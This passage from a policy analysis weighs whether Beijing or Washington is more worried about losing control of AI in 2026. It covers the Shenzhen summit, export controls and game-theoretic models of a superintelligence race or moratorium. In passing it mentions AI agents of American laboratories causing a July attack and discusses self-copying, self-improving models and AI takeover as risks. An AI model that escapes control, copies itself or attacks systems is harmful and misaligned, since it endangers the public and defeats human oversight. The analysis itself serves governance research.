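jacquesthibs collected reactions to the essay. Matt Sheehan called its language on existential risk the strongest to have appeared in so authoritative an outlet. But some readers took the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers took the phrase that English speakers translate as "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) in a looser sense, as a burst of progress. The looser reading is possible, but it doesn't remove the warning about human survival, which the author stated separately and plainly.

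The author's remedies are much milder than the warning. *Qiushi*'s summary of them included red lines for safety and permanent human control, but also room for industry to experiment. The author wrote that technology keeps advancing faster than governance, so researchers should develop faster ways to identify risks, trace software flaws and detect fakes. Proposals for pacing would instead close that gap by slowing the technology. The author wanted international cooperation to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, to build trust.

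Starting with the weather is an odd response to a danger that might end humanity, but the author argued that rivalry had destroyed too much trust for governments to begin with harder subjects. The author blamed this on "certain countries" that had treated AI as a security weapon, imposed repeated export controls and formed exclusive clubs. The essay supports the weak form of the premise quite strongly, since an author who thinks no country can manage such a risk alone has a reason to talk. It doesn't support the concession claim, because the author asked other countries to give things up and offered nothing on China's behalf.

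### The Shenzhen summit

On the day the essay appeared, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also covered data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said that remote access had now "been curtailed" and that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, Washington added Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies, one of them linked to Alibaba, to its export control blacklist, according to a Caixin headline of 24 November.

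Xi had made looser chip controls one of his main requests in September, so this was effectively a refusal. Beijing did not cancel the summit or the discussion of AI in response, which is mild evidence that it valued the talks for their own sake, although it also had tariffs and much else to discuss with Trump.

When the leaders met on 19 November, their public positions still seemed far apart. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump warned against regulation that could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. Xi also called for deeper cooperation on AI at the Asia-Pacific leaders' gathering.

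A day later Trump sounded different. He had taken no formal questions in China (Ordoñez, 2026, *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin*), but back at the White House he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". He said of superintelligence, "It may be too super." In September he had said that his only guardrail was the Justice Department.

jacquesthibs found that Trump did not define the guardrails and that China's short record of the meeting added little. Trump may have meant the incident channel and an understanding about military AI, neither of which regulates what American companies build. If so, he did not contradict his warning from the day before. His mention of guardrails is better evidence of a change in tone than of a new policy.

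Bessent described the military understanding on television the same day, but his wording varied. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and finally that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The first version would require a person to take part whenever a drone chose a target, while the last would let a general approve an offensive and leave every later decision to machines. Udinmwen reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

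The understanding covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is only loosely connected to loss of control. A military can keep a person in every chain of command without knowing whether a laboratory is about to lose control of a model. The understanding therefore shows that both governments fear an accidental war, or want to appear responsible, but it shows little about which of them worries more about losing control of AI.

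The promised second round of the AI dialogue is harder to trace. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as still to come and said no public statement explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. A week later, Gilad Abiri's article in Caixin still described the round as set for November. Abiri suggested that the round move on to what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, since an alert helps only after something has gone wrong.

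Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the round took place. It may have happened quietly (China's commerce ministry mentioned September's dialogue only after it was over), or officials may have counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the round. If it was delayed, the two governments missed the first deadline they had set themselves, and nothing public indicates which was responsible.

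### Which government looked more worried

The table uses four measures to compare how worried the two governments are, because no single measure captures this. It starts with the one furthest from the countries' leaders.

| Measure | China in 2026 | United States in 2026 | More worried about loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leading laboratories do | Few public warnings; open pursuit of self-improving AI | Many public warnings; pursuit of self-improving AI | United States |
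| Binding rules | Compulsory registration and testing; guidance on loss of control | Secret limits on a few frontier models; state laws; voluntary promises | Unclear |
| Security agencies' priorities | Political stability, then cyberthreats | Too little published evidence | Unclear |
| Leaders' words | Xi named loss of control and kept asking for human control | Trump resisted limits, then spoke of joint guardrails | China |

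Leaders and staff at American laboratories sound more worried than those at Chinese ones. At the Security Council in September, Amodei proposed that governments start with easy agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to check on one another. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Chinese companies have been quieter. Concordia AI found that only half of the leading developers had reported safety test results, which fits this pattern, but some of the others may have run tests without publishing them.

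Chinese laboratories are also pursuing self-improvement openly. jacquesthibs reported that Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". Zhipu had signed the 2025 call for AI red lines, which did not forbid self-improvement. jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AI that matches humans but not yet in AI that far surpasses them, a view that could make self-improvement seem like ordinary engineering.

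ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* offers a reason for Chinese calm about loss of control. Many Chinese scientists expect human-level AI to need experience of the physical world, so they don't foresee software that rapidly rewrites itself into something far more capable. They are also short of computing power. ChinaTalk expects that even if Beijing decided to race for AGI, it would not rush to build the kind of system American laboratories have in mind. A sudden loss of control would therefore seem remote to these scientists, though slower self-improvement could still lead to one.

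However, the laboratories' behavior is weak evidence about their governments, and American laboratories have not been especially restrained either. Their own agents caused the July attack. But Beijing shares some responsibility for what Chinese companies attempt. China's current Five-Year Plan treats AGI as a goal separate from general-purpose large models, according to ChinaTalk. Meanwhile, the state's standards committee warns companies about self-improvement.

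Whether China or the United States has stronger binding rules depends on which rules are counted. China's system is broader, and companies must register many AI services and submit them for testing. But much of that system polices content, and its most explicit warnings about loss of control are in nonbinding guidance. The United States has fewer general rules, but its government took particular frontier models off the market. Those models were dangerous mainly because they could hack, so the intervention doesn't prove that Washington feared losing control of them. State laws, such as Illinois's audit requirement, come from legislatures that have no part in the talks with China.

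It would be easier to compare how much Beijing and Washington worry about loss of control if China had a model like Mythos. ChinaTalk's team imagined that Beijing might let the developer release such a model with little interference, give ministries and trusted companies access first, or keep it inside laboratories and ministries so that outsiders heard only rumours. Forcing a delay in an open release would be a credible sign of concern about dangerous models, because Beijing would be giving up the benefits of an earlier release. Secrecy would be much harder to interpret, because a government might hide a model out of fear or because it wanted to use it.

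The evidence on security agencies is too uneven to show whether Beijing's worry more about loss of control than Washington's. Chen, who heads China's main civilian intelligence service, set out his priorities clearly in his essay, and loss of control is not near the top. There is nothing similar for the United States. The Treasury ran the American side of the talks, and Bessent mostly spoke about terrorists, incident alerts and "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in attacks. His remarks suggest that American officials also put misuse first, but as Treasury secretary he doesn't speak for the intelligence agencies.

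Beijing looks more worried on the last measure, what leaders say. Xi raised human control in July, September and November, while Trump spent most of the year promising to leave AI alone. The premise is about leaders, so this is the most direct measure of the four, but it is also the easiest for a government to do well on. Xi has not asked Chinese laboratories to slow down, and each appeal for human control helps China look responsible beside a president who mocks regulation. An adviser who still relies on the premise is relying on a difference between the two leaders' speeches, which narrowed in November when Trump worried aloud that AI might be "too super".

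## What happens to each proposal if the premise is wrong or out of date

When a policy is based on a difference between two leaders' speeches, the harm from misreading that difference depends on the kind of mistake. This is because a government that only pretends to worry about losing control of AI behaves differently from one that worries about something else.

### Four ways to be wrong

- **Diplomatic show:** Beijing talks about loss of control mainly to gain standing abroad.
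- **A different fear:** Beijing is frightened, but of unrest, unemployment or cyberattacks.
- **Fear of falling behind:** Beijing worries about loss of control, but worries more about losing ground to the United States.
- **A worried Washington:** American leaders have become as worried as Chinese ones, or more so.

The Chinese government may support the China AI Safety and Development Association for diplomatic show. Singer and colleagues concluded that this support probably came mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions. In mid-2025 the association represented China abroad but did not test models at home. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July speech, pointed out that as Chinese models approach the frontier, Beijing has more reason to show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns. Lu left open whether the change was strategic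 or opportunistic. But people can do real work in a body their government supports for show, and Singer and colleagues thought the experts behind this one appeared genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks.

There is also some evidence that Beijing worries more about other AI risks. In early 2026, Sheehan asked about 12 people who inform Chinese regulation and company policy to rank a list of AI risks over the coming decade. Misinformation and job losses virtually tied for first place, far ahead of the other risks, including catastrophic risk. Two years earlier, the participants had ranked job losses sixth out of seven. Sheehan calls these surveys very unscientific, but the change in the jobs ranking suggests that Chinese priorities can shift quickly, so Beijing's fears may be different by 2028.

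Fear of falling behind has the longest record of changing Beijing's AI policy. In a history of that policy since 2017, the Carnegie Endowment found that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak. For example, the internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT showed how far behind China was. The draft required developers to ensure that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which was effectively impossible. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version in July was much softer. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the change "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The rules mostly governed content, so the episode shows how Beijing weighs control against growth in general. Beijing may be less willing to compromise over a danger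 to its own survival.

The premise could be right about Beijing and still be false, if Washington is at least as worried. The weak form of the premise, that Beijing is worried enough to talk, could still be true. American behaviour in September was mixed. Washington proposed the incident channel, but according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His motive is an American version of the fear of falling behind.

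### An invented example

Some simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows why these differences matter. Suppose each government either holds back from building superintelligence or races to build it, and each has its own estimate, *q*, of the chance that racing ends in catastrophe.

- If both hold back, each gets 0.
- A government that races alone gets +10, or −90 in a catastrophe, which it expects with chance *q*.
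- A government that holds back while its rival races gets −8, or −90 with chance *q*.
- If both race, each gets 0, or −90 with a chance 5 percentage points higher than *q*, because both are in a hurry.

Racing alone is therefore worth 10 × (1 − *q*) − 90 × *q*, or 10 − 100*q*, which is positive only if *q* is below 10%. So a government that trusts its rival to keep a deal will also keep it only if its own *q* is above 10%.

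The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches the same cut-off by similar reasoning, assuming that a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. If it were 99 times as bad, a 1% chance of catastrophe would be enough.

| Outcome for the government | Beijing at 20% | Beijing at 2% | Washington at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | −10 | +8 | +5 |
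| It holds back, its rival races | −24.4 | −9.6 | −12.1 |
| Both race | −22.5 | −6.3 | −9 |

Suppose Beijing puts the risk of losing control at 20% and Washington puts it at 5%, so the premise is true by a wide margin. Both would rather hold back together than race together, and both would sign a deal. But Washington would then gain 5 points by cheating. Beijing can work this out, and because its payoff is −22.5 if it also races and −24.4 if it holds back alone, it races too. If both estimates were 6 percentage points higher, at 26% and 11%, the gap would be the same, but neither side would gain by cheating and the deal could hold. In this example, the outcome depends on how worried each side is rather than on the gap between them.

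A signature is also weak evidence of worry. At 2%, Beijing would still sign, because 0 is better than −6.3, and would then gain 8 by cheating. Even a government that saw no danger in racing alone would sign, because it would still lose 4.5 points in a race between two hurried rivals. Willingness to talk is at least as hard to interpret. Bessent attributes Beijing's willingness to the American lead, while the Chinese commentators whom Asia Times (2026) quoted in July said that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race.

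Fear of falling behind can make Beijing race even if its worry about loss of control stays the same. With *q* at 20%, Beijing would keep a deal with a partner it trusted, but it may suspect Washington of cheating. With the numbers above, it would race only if it put the chance of American cheating at more than 84%. If Beijing expected second place to mean living under American domination, and so to lose it 50 points instead of 8, a 22% chance of cheating would be enough to make it race.

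*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a model that treats defeat by a rival as being as bad as an AI takeover, but notes that states would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by machines. Allowing for that preference makes cheating more tempting in some cases, particularly when the perceived chance of catastrophe is low.

### A published model of a moratorium

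Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a more careful model to find out when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a country's own interest. Two countries each choose to pause or to race. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but if the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of what it built. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both countries *C*. If the rival is pausing, a country does best to pause too when

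*C* ≥ (*W* ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15 ÷ *σ*)) × *p* − 1

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing the race safely is as good as winning it) to 1 (the winner takes everything). The symbol *σ* stands for uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, and *p* is the rival's chance of winning if both countries behave alike. The condition is easier to meet when winning matters less, the technology is more uncertain, or the rival is less likely to win.

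With *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, two evenly matched countries will both keep to a pause if they think a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. That threshold falls to about 0.8 if either *W* is 0.7 or *σ* is 0.2. At the original values, if the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, each country wants to pause only if the other does, so the result depends on trust. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) had already argued that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Above 8.9, each country would pause even if its rival raced.

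A technological lead changes the result. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning an even contest, it will keep a mutual pause however small *C* is, but the country behind will do so only if *C* is at least about 3.6. If both countries put *C* between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other country races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

The model therefore sets a higher threshold for the country that is behind, but it does not require that country to be more worried than its rival. Suppose China is behind. If both governments put *C* at 5, a pause would last even though Beijing was no more worried than Washington. If Washington put *C* at 0.5 and Beijing put it at 2, the premise would be true, but Beijing would still race.

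Roussel and colleagues assume the same *C* for both countries and leave different beliefs to future work. They also treat each country as a single rational actor that makes one choice, and in their model the contest ends as soon as either side wins. The 15% is their own estimate from surveys of AI researchers. A government that expected a much smaller risk would need a larger *C* before it stopped racing.

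"Pause" also has an unusual meaning in the model. A country that pauses takes every precaution but can still build superintelligence and win, so a strong leader loses nothing by pausing. That resembles Dario Amodei's pacing more than MIRI's halt, under which nobody would build superintelligence. A halt would stop the leader from winning, so the leader might well be the one tempted to cheat, as Washington is in the invented example.

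Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. But most of their evidence of government action comes from 2023 and 2024, so we can learn little from it about Beijing or Washington now. It includes Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force.

### Five proposals and four failures

The table gives an estimate of what Washington would lose if it adopted each proposal in the mistaken belief that Beijing was more worried. The ratings are judgements, and several could reasonably be one step higher or lower. Sharing safety methods includes publishing safety research openly, and the halt is assumed to lack reliable verification.

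| Proposal | Diplomatic show | A different fear | Fear of falling behind | A worried Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety methods | Small: some wasted meetings | Small: the agenda moves to hacking and weapons | Moderate: some methods help China catch up | None |
| Pacing | Moderate: a joint statement and no slowdown | Moderate: limits on hacking tools only | Large: China uses an American slowdown to overtake | None |
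| Red lines | Moderate: a rule that Beijing does not enforce | Small for weapons, large for self-copying | Moderate: rules fail wherever secret breaches pay | None |
| Leverage | Large: Washington pays for gestures | Large: Washington pays for the wrong measures | Large: chips or pressure speed up Chinese AI | Moderate: Beijing can demand more |
| Unverified halt | Very large: China may build superintelligence in secret | Very large: the same | Very large: the same, with a stronger motive | None |

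Sharing methods would still be useful if the premise were wrong or out of date, because neither side's safety work depends on what the other side does. Much of the sharing doesn't depend on governments either. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been the largest foreign partner of American researchers since 2017, through a trade war and the chip controls, although American researchers still do most AI safety work without foreign co-authors. Former officials told Chow that talks are useful for gathering intelligence. That argument also holds if Chinese concern is feigned, because American delegates can still learn where Chinese AI is strong and weak.

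Open safety research would still help if the premise is wrong or outdated, because its benefits depend on Chinese engineers, not the Politburo. The exception is if Chinese companies fear falling behind, since they would then look hardest for the parts of the research that make models more capable.

The two parts of pacing carry different risks. Asking Beijing whether it would consider a slowdown risks almost nothing, and a well-informed answer would help to show which of the failures, if any, is real. An actual slowdown would make American companies lose ground if China carried on. Amodei limits the damage by slowing them only within their lead, but this depends on estimating the lead accurately. If the lead were three months and Washington believed it was eight, American companies could be behind before they noticed.

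Whether a red line would survive if the premise is wrong depends on what it prohibits. Beijing has its own reasons to stop AI from helping terrorists with a pathogen, so it would probably support that red line even if its main fear were something other than loss of control. A ban on models that copy themselves depends on a government taking escape seriously enough to police its own companies. Fear of falling behind would mainly undermine rules that a country could gain from breaking in secret, such as a ban on self-improvement.

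Leverage is the only proposal that all four failures would damage. If Beijing is only pretending to be concerned, Washington might give up advanced chips in exchange for tests that exist only on paper. If Beijing fears something else, it might sincerely offer stricter labels on synthetic video when Washington wanted limits on self-improving models. If Washington is worried, the other proposals are unharmed, but Beijing can hold out for better terms in this one.

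McGuire's proposal to press Beijing from a long lead is a partial exception, because it relies on Chinese fear of American power and depends little on whether Beijing's talk of runaway AI is sincere. The difficulty is that a lead of 18 or 24 months could make Beijing loosen its AI rules, as the Carnegie Endowment says it did in 2023 when ChatGPT and the first chip controls made it feel weak. Washington would then face less careful Chinese laboratories for some time before it got any agreement. Chinese commentators also told Asia Times that more curbs would backfire, though they would have said so in any case.

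There is better evidence that Beijing wants relief from American restrictions. After the July conference in Shanghai, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that export controls and American blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main Chinese grievance. Removing companies from the blacklists was the goodwill gesture Chinese contacts requested most. This shows that Washington has something to offer, but not that Beijing would agree to safety measures in return.

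An unverified halt could do the most harm. It relies on each government wanting to keep the agreement even when it could break it undetected, so any of the three failures on the Chinese side might lead to secret development. Reliable inspection would greatly lower the ratings for those failures, because it would give even an unworried government a reason to comply. It would also help if Washington were worried, since without inspection a halt needs both governments to be frightened, and the premise covers only Beijing.

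### The cost of wrongly dismissing Chinese concern

Washington can also make the opposite mistake and refuse a good deal because it thinks Beijing is only pretending to be worried. Suppose in the invented example that Washington is at 12%, which is high enough for it to keep a deal. If Beijing is really at 20% but Washington believes it is at 2%, Washington refuses to sign and both sides race. Washington's payoff is then −15.3, instead of the 0 it could have had with a deal.

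If Washington instead trusts Beijing when Beijing's figure is really 2%, Washington holds back while Beijing races, and it gets −17.8, only 2.5 points worse than if both had raced. On these numbers, Washington should sign if it thinks there is more than a 14% chance that Beijing will keep its word.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that Washington loses just 8 points by coming second. If the loss were 50 points, Washington would need to be 72% confident. Some of the American disagreement about whether to trust China is therefore probably about how bad second place would be. A senator who thinks a Chinese lead would end American independence can demand far more proof than one who thinks it would mean lost exports, even if they agree about Beijing's sincerity.

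Wrongly dismissing Chinese concern can also produce evidence that seems to justify the dismissal. A Beijing at 20% races if it expects Washington to race. American officials would then see new data centres and secretive laboratories, and conclude that China's talk of human control had been insincere. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, warn Washington against provoking a race that everyone could lose. In their view, racing exposes the United States to the risk that China overtakes it, that the rivalry leads to war, and that people lose control of AI.

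Dismissal would also weaken the people in China who worry most about loss of control. Singer and colleagues thought the founders of the China AI Safety and Development Association could use their position in international discussions to influence policy at home. If American experts refused to meet them, that position would give them less influence in Beijing.

The losses from refusing proposals don't justify accepting every one. Refusing to exchange testing methods gives up an easily obtained benefit and provides very little protection. Refusing an unverified halt also gives up a benefit if Beijing was sincere, but it avoids by far the largest loss in the table.

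### First steps, checks and review dates

Washington can protect itself against both mistakes by starting with measures it can stop, such as the incident channel. If Beijing never uses the channel honestly, Washington will have given away a few warnings and can send fewer. After the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argued in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the two governments should get used to talking before they face an emergency.

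Other goodwill gestures are harder to undo than they look. Washington can quickly put a company back on a blacklist, but it can't recover the chips the company bought in the meantime. Published research can't be taken back either. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the September talks left out chip controls, which kept the first step reversible.

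Verification can deter cheating even by a government that worries little about losing control of AI. Suppose in the invented example that inspectors might catch a cheat early enough for the other side to resume the race on equal terms. If Washington puts the risk at 5%, it would get 5 points by cheating undetected and −9 if caught, so a 36% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. If Beijing puts the risk at 2%, deterring it would take a 56% chance. The less worried a government is, the better the inspections must be, but they need not be perfect. They do have to find a secret project before it succeeds, which is a serious limit while hidden clusters of chips remain so hard to find.

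Any agreement should also lapse on set dates unless both sides renew it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a "type shift" problem, in which a government's intentions can change when new people take office or when the same people come close to overwhelming power. A sincere promise made in 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to what that government intends in 2029. The Carnegie Endowment's history suggests an extra review whenever China's view of its own position changes sharply, for instance after a Chinese laboratory takes the lead.

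These reviews should be scheduled separately from trade talks. According to AsiaOne, the future of the tariff truce will probably be decided at the December meeting in Miami, so that meeting would be a poor time to renew commitments on AI.

### Costly signals

Reviewers would need something to look at besides speeches. Patell and Guest borrow a classification of costly signals from the study of international relations:

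- **Tying hands:** a government makes it more expensive to break its word later, for example by a public promise that voters will remember.
- **Sunk costs:** it pays at once and gets nothing back.
- **Installment costs:** it commits itself to payments in the future, whatever it does.
- **Reducible costs:** it pays at once but recovers some of the money by keeping its promise, as with a deposit.

One paper discusses how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Proving that a government worries about loss of control is a different task, but it raises the same difficulty. When cheating offers an enormous gain, a dishonest government will sacrifice a great deal to look honest.

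In the invented example, a deal that Washington keeps is worth 22.5 points to a Beijing that puts the risk of losing control of AI at 20%, because it avoids a race. The deal is worth 14.3 points to a Beijing that puts the risk at 2% and plans to cheat. Giving up 18 points upfront would therefore make sense only for the worried Beijing, so Washington could believe the gesture. But if the value of racing alone rises from 10 points to 30, the cheat at 2% gains about 34 points from the deal, while an honest government at 30% gains 31.5. No upfront sacrifice can then distinguish them, because the cheat would be willing to give up more.

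Because the prize from superintelligence might be very large, acts that bind a government later are more convincing than expensive gestures now. Patell and Guest think reducible costs, such as assets a government would forfeit if it broke a promise, are among the more promising signals, though they admit nobody has much experience using them this way. Even these costs may be too small if the winner expects to escape any punishment.

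Several more ordinary acts would still be informative, if observers keep the other explanations in mind.

| Government | Act to look for | Why it would suggest worry | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | A state body tests models for deception and self-copying, and can delay their release | It slows Chinese companies that want to catch up | The Party wants more power over the industry |
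| China | Limits on publishing the strongest open models | Chinese companies lose users abroad | Fear of hacking, or of losing know-how to foreigners |
| United States | A law that limits how soon new models may help build their successors | It gives up speed, and a president can't cancel it alone | Pressure from voters |
| United States | Publication of the secret rules for frontier models | Outsiders can see whether the government applies them | A court orders it |

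Reuters reported on 7 July that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese AI models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) recounts the report and interprets it as a sign of growing concern about what the models could do in cyberattacks. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that it was unclear whether the discussion came from worry about alignment or about leaking technology. China's October draft exempted technology that open-source releases had already made public, which makes the draft a weak sign that Beijing fears dangerous models.

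The same caution applies to the American record, since Washington temporarily limited Anthropic's models in response to hacking. The Center for American Progress reported lawsuits to force the release of the secret rules. Beijing would learn more if the administration published them before losing in court than if a judge ordered it to.
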